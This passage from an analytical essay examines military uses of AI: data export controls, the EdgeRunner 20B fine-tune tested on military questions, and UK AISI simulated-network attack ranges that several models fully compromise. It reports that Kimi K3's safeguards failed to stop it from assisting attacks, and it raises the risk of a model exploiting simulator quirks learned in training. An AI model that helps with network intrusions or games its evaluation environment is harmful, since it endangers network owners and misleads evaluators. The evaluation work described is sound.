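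Khlaaf and colleagues would control data instead. They suggest extending American arms-export rules, which already cover some military data, to data that supports AI for surveillance, command and similar uses. They would also keep personal information out of the training data of commercial models, because an enemy could use a model trained on it to identify and track people.

Their argument is persuasive for recognition systems, where the training data largely determines what a system can do. It is weaker as a general case against compute thresholds. They say that thresholds "falsely correlate" compute with capability, but larger models tend to perform better on general tests when other things are equal, as the comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models showed. Data controls also have gaps, because they can stop a military from buying other people's data but not from recording radar signals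 with its own aircraft.

General models can also help build narrow ones. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help the Pentagon's computers recognise battlefield conditions. If generated images can replace scarce photographs, a better general model might produce a better small recognition model, but the proposal is not evidence that this works.

### Answering questions about doctrine

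Much staff work consists of finding, translating and summarising documents. In August 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Chinese military unit asked for a system, using an open-weight DeepSeek model, that could translate, answer questions, extract key information and draft documents.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of such a system. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models to run on laptops and other local computers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from a large collection of military documents and websites. To make the records, one language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from its sections, and a third corrected or rejected the weak ones.

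The training run was small. It made ten passes through the records, with no sequence longer than 4,096 tokens. Even if every record were that long and all of the model's roughly 20 billion parameters worked on every token, the run would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the 10²² at which MIRI's treaty would start requiring approval. The estimate leaves out the compute for writing the records and for more than 40 trial runs.

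FitzGerald and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, at three settings for how long the models reason before answering. In this table, a win means EdgeRunner 20B made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting, and a tie means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Test set | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
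|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mostly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

In total, the small model, which runs on a laptop, has three wins, seven ties and two losses. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that it can match GPT-5 on military tasks. However, a tie on a small test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. On the cyber questions at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so it could be better than GPT-5 at these questions or much worse.

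The company keeps the actual scores secret, but the error bars give a rough idea of them. On a pass/fail test with n questions, a model with error rate e has this standard error, as a share of its errors:

√((1 − e) / (n × e))

GPT-5's standard error on the cyber questions was 41%, which implies an error rate of about 4%, or six wrong answers out of 142. If graders gave partial marks, the true figure would be lower. EdgeRunner made 39% more errors, which at the 4% rate would be about two extra wrong answers. A test on which GPT-5 gets nearly everything right can't show much about what a better model would add.

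The same calculation puts GPT-5's error rate on the 5,000 general questions at up to 40%. This set is hard enough to separate the models and large enough to measure small differences. EdgeRunner won at medium reasoning with 5.4% fewer errors, a difference of at most about two percentage points.

With twelve comparisons, some differences may look significant by chance. FitzGerald and colleagues counted a result as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Under a stricter threshold that allows for twelve tests (0.05 / 12, or about 0.004), both losses and one win, on general knowledge at medium reasoning, remain significant.

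The company used a version of the process that produced the training data, with different instructions, to write three of the four test sets. Army officers then checked the questions. The developers removed questions that closely matched training records, but this would miss questions about the same fact in different words, and the model may also have picked up the style of the expected answers. A language model based on Meta's Llama 3.3 graded the answers. The cyber set avoids most of these problems because a former Army cyber expert wrote it without AI, but it is the smallest. Outsiders can't check the questions, though the company says it will let American service members and government employees audit them.

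The main results lack two comparisons. FitzGerald and colleagues scored the original gpt-oss-20b only on general tests, so the results don't show how much the 1.6 million records improved its military answers, if at all. The main text also describes no document search in the military tests, so GPT-5 apparently had to answer from memory. A staff officer would normally give it the manual, and EdgeRunner's own product lets users select a document and shows them the passages behind each answer. On questions with answers in a manual, both GPT-5 and the original gpt-oss-20b would probably have done better if given the manual.

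The developers call their aim "knowledge injection" and distinguish it from better reasoning, and their other experiments fit this description. They also trained the model on step-by-step reasoning that the larger gpt-oss-120b wrote for every training record. This made results on the 5,000 general questions worse at every setting, and its effect on the small sets was mixed. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to recall what the manuals contain without making it better at working through new problems.

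Fine-tuning also did little harm to the model's other abilities. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original at all three reasoning settings on six public tests, including school mathematics, difficult science questions and following instructions. The only significant loss among the 18 comparisons was in school mathematics at the low setting.

For questions that a manual answers, a small base model with the right documents is therefore probably good enough, whether it is trained on the documents or uses a tool to search them. Classified documents could add more (the asset gain that Goemans and colleagues describe). Small models are also fast enough to run on a personal computer. The company found that gpt-oss-20b writes 262 tokens a second on a high-end desktop graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, and a still usable 23 a second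 on a MacBook Air.

A rule on pretraining would barely affect this kind of work, because gpt-oss-20b is already public.

### Attacking and defending networks

EdgeRunner's cyber questions cover topics such as compliance, training and incident response. A soldier can answer them all well without being able to break into anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the ability to break in with a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model starts with a foothold inside it and must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

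No model had finished it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, completing an average of 22 steps. The table shows that result and the complete runs that AISI and its partners have reported since.

| Model | Weights | Reported | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
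| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

AISI reported in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Small improvements in reliability make a model much more likely to finish a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 93% of steps to finish one attack in ten, 96% to finish three in ten and 98% to finish six in ten.

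AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, the only tasks it covers. AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated networks.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the stronger Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then got stuck. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber work even when it was released.

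AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Like the general estimates of the lag, these results don't predict when open models will match newer closed ones. AISI says this about the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

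Kimi K3 was the first test of that. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was significantly weaker than the newest closed models at attacking the simulated network and at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 and that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

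Still, K3 finished The Last Ones once, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes. Moonshot later published its weights, so an army can now download a model that has completed the whole attack. That was about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. But K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

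These results show that better models are better at attacking networks, but not how much of the advantage comes from pretraining, because AISI compared finished models that differed in both their base and their later training. The success rate on The Last Ones doubled within about a month between two versions of the same model, Mythos Preview. AISI has not explained what changed, but later training is a more likely cause than new pretraining. A model that stalls might lack knowledge of hacking, or it might lose track of a long task, and a scaffold or reinforcement learning could help with the second weakness.

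The simulated networks are also easier to attack than a real military target because they have no defenders watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that finishes The Last Ones might fail against a well-protected network, and the best models' advantage could be larger or smaller there.

At the prices developers advertised, using 100 million tokens on an attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. An army could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts don't help if the attack includes a step the model always fails.

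Routine network defence depends much less on the base model. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to detect intruders, display network traffic and spot unusual activity, but note that existing security software can already do many of these jobs at least in part, and that the documents seldom named any AI technique. Searching one's own software for unknown flaws depends more on the base model, because a defender needs the same skills as an attacker and needs them sooner. A delay of four to seven months therefore matters more for this task than for a translation system.

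### Planning and decision support

Planning operations and advising commanders is the military use with the least evidence. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems to help commanders plan their response to major events, predict social unrest and direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One request was for large foundation models that work with specialised models on video, images, speech and text. The researchers think China's military is particularly interested in such systems because its leaders don't trust their own officers' judgement.

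Interest in these systems doesn't show that they work, or that a better base model would improve them. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often escalated conflicts, in patterns that were hard to predict. FitzGerald and colleagues list "synthesis of military plans" among the tasks on which a small local model can match one in the cloud, but none of their four test sets measures whether a model can write an operational plan that would work. Recalling what a manual says about river crossings helps a planner, but an enemy who has read the same manual will try something it doesn't cover.

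A good test would separate the effect of the base model from the effect of everything added to it. It could include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each as published and after identical fine-tuning, along with a closed frontier model and a team of human staff officers. All of them would get the same maps, manuals, tools and time.

Officers from outside the companies would write the scenarios and keep them secret until the test. The tester would run each plan in a simulator that tracks movement, fuel and weapons, against human opponents who can change their own plans. Partway through, the tester would introduce a setback, such as the loss of a bridge, and each planner would have to respond. Simulation is better than marking plans against a reference answer, as EdgeRunner's tests do, because a good plan may look nothing like the reference. The simulator should differ from any the developers used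 for reinforcement learning, so that a model can't win by exploiting quirks it learned in training.

Such a test would be expensive. By the usual statistical formula, a tester needs almost 400 operations per planner to have an 80% chance of telling a planner that wins 60% of its operations from one that wins 50%. Giving every planner the same scenarios would reduce the number somewhat. EdgeRunner's largest test has 5,000 questions, but a computer can mark each answer in seconds, while a simulated operation with human opponents may take a day.

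The comparison between the two open models after identical fine-tuning matters most for a limit on pretraining. If the small model planned as well as the large one, and both came close to the frontier model, such a limit would do little to restrain military planning, because good enough base models are already public. If the large model stayed clearly ahead, the limit would matter much more. The models might also do equally well until the bridge was lost, after which only the larger ones found a new route. In that case, an army with a small model could manage routine operations well, and a better base model would help it mainly when the enemy surprised it.
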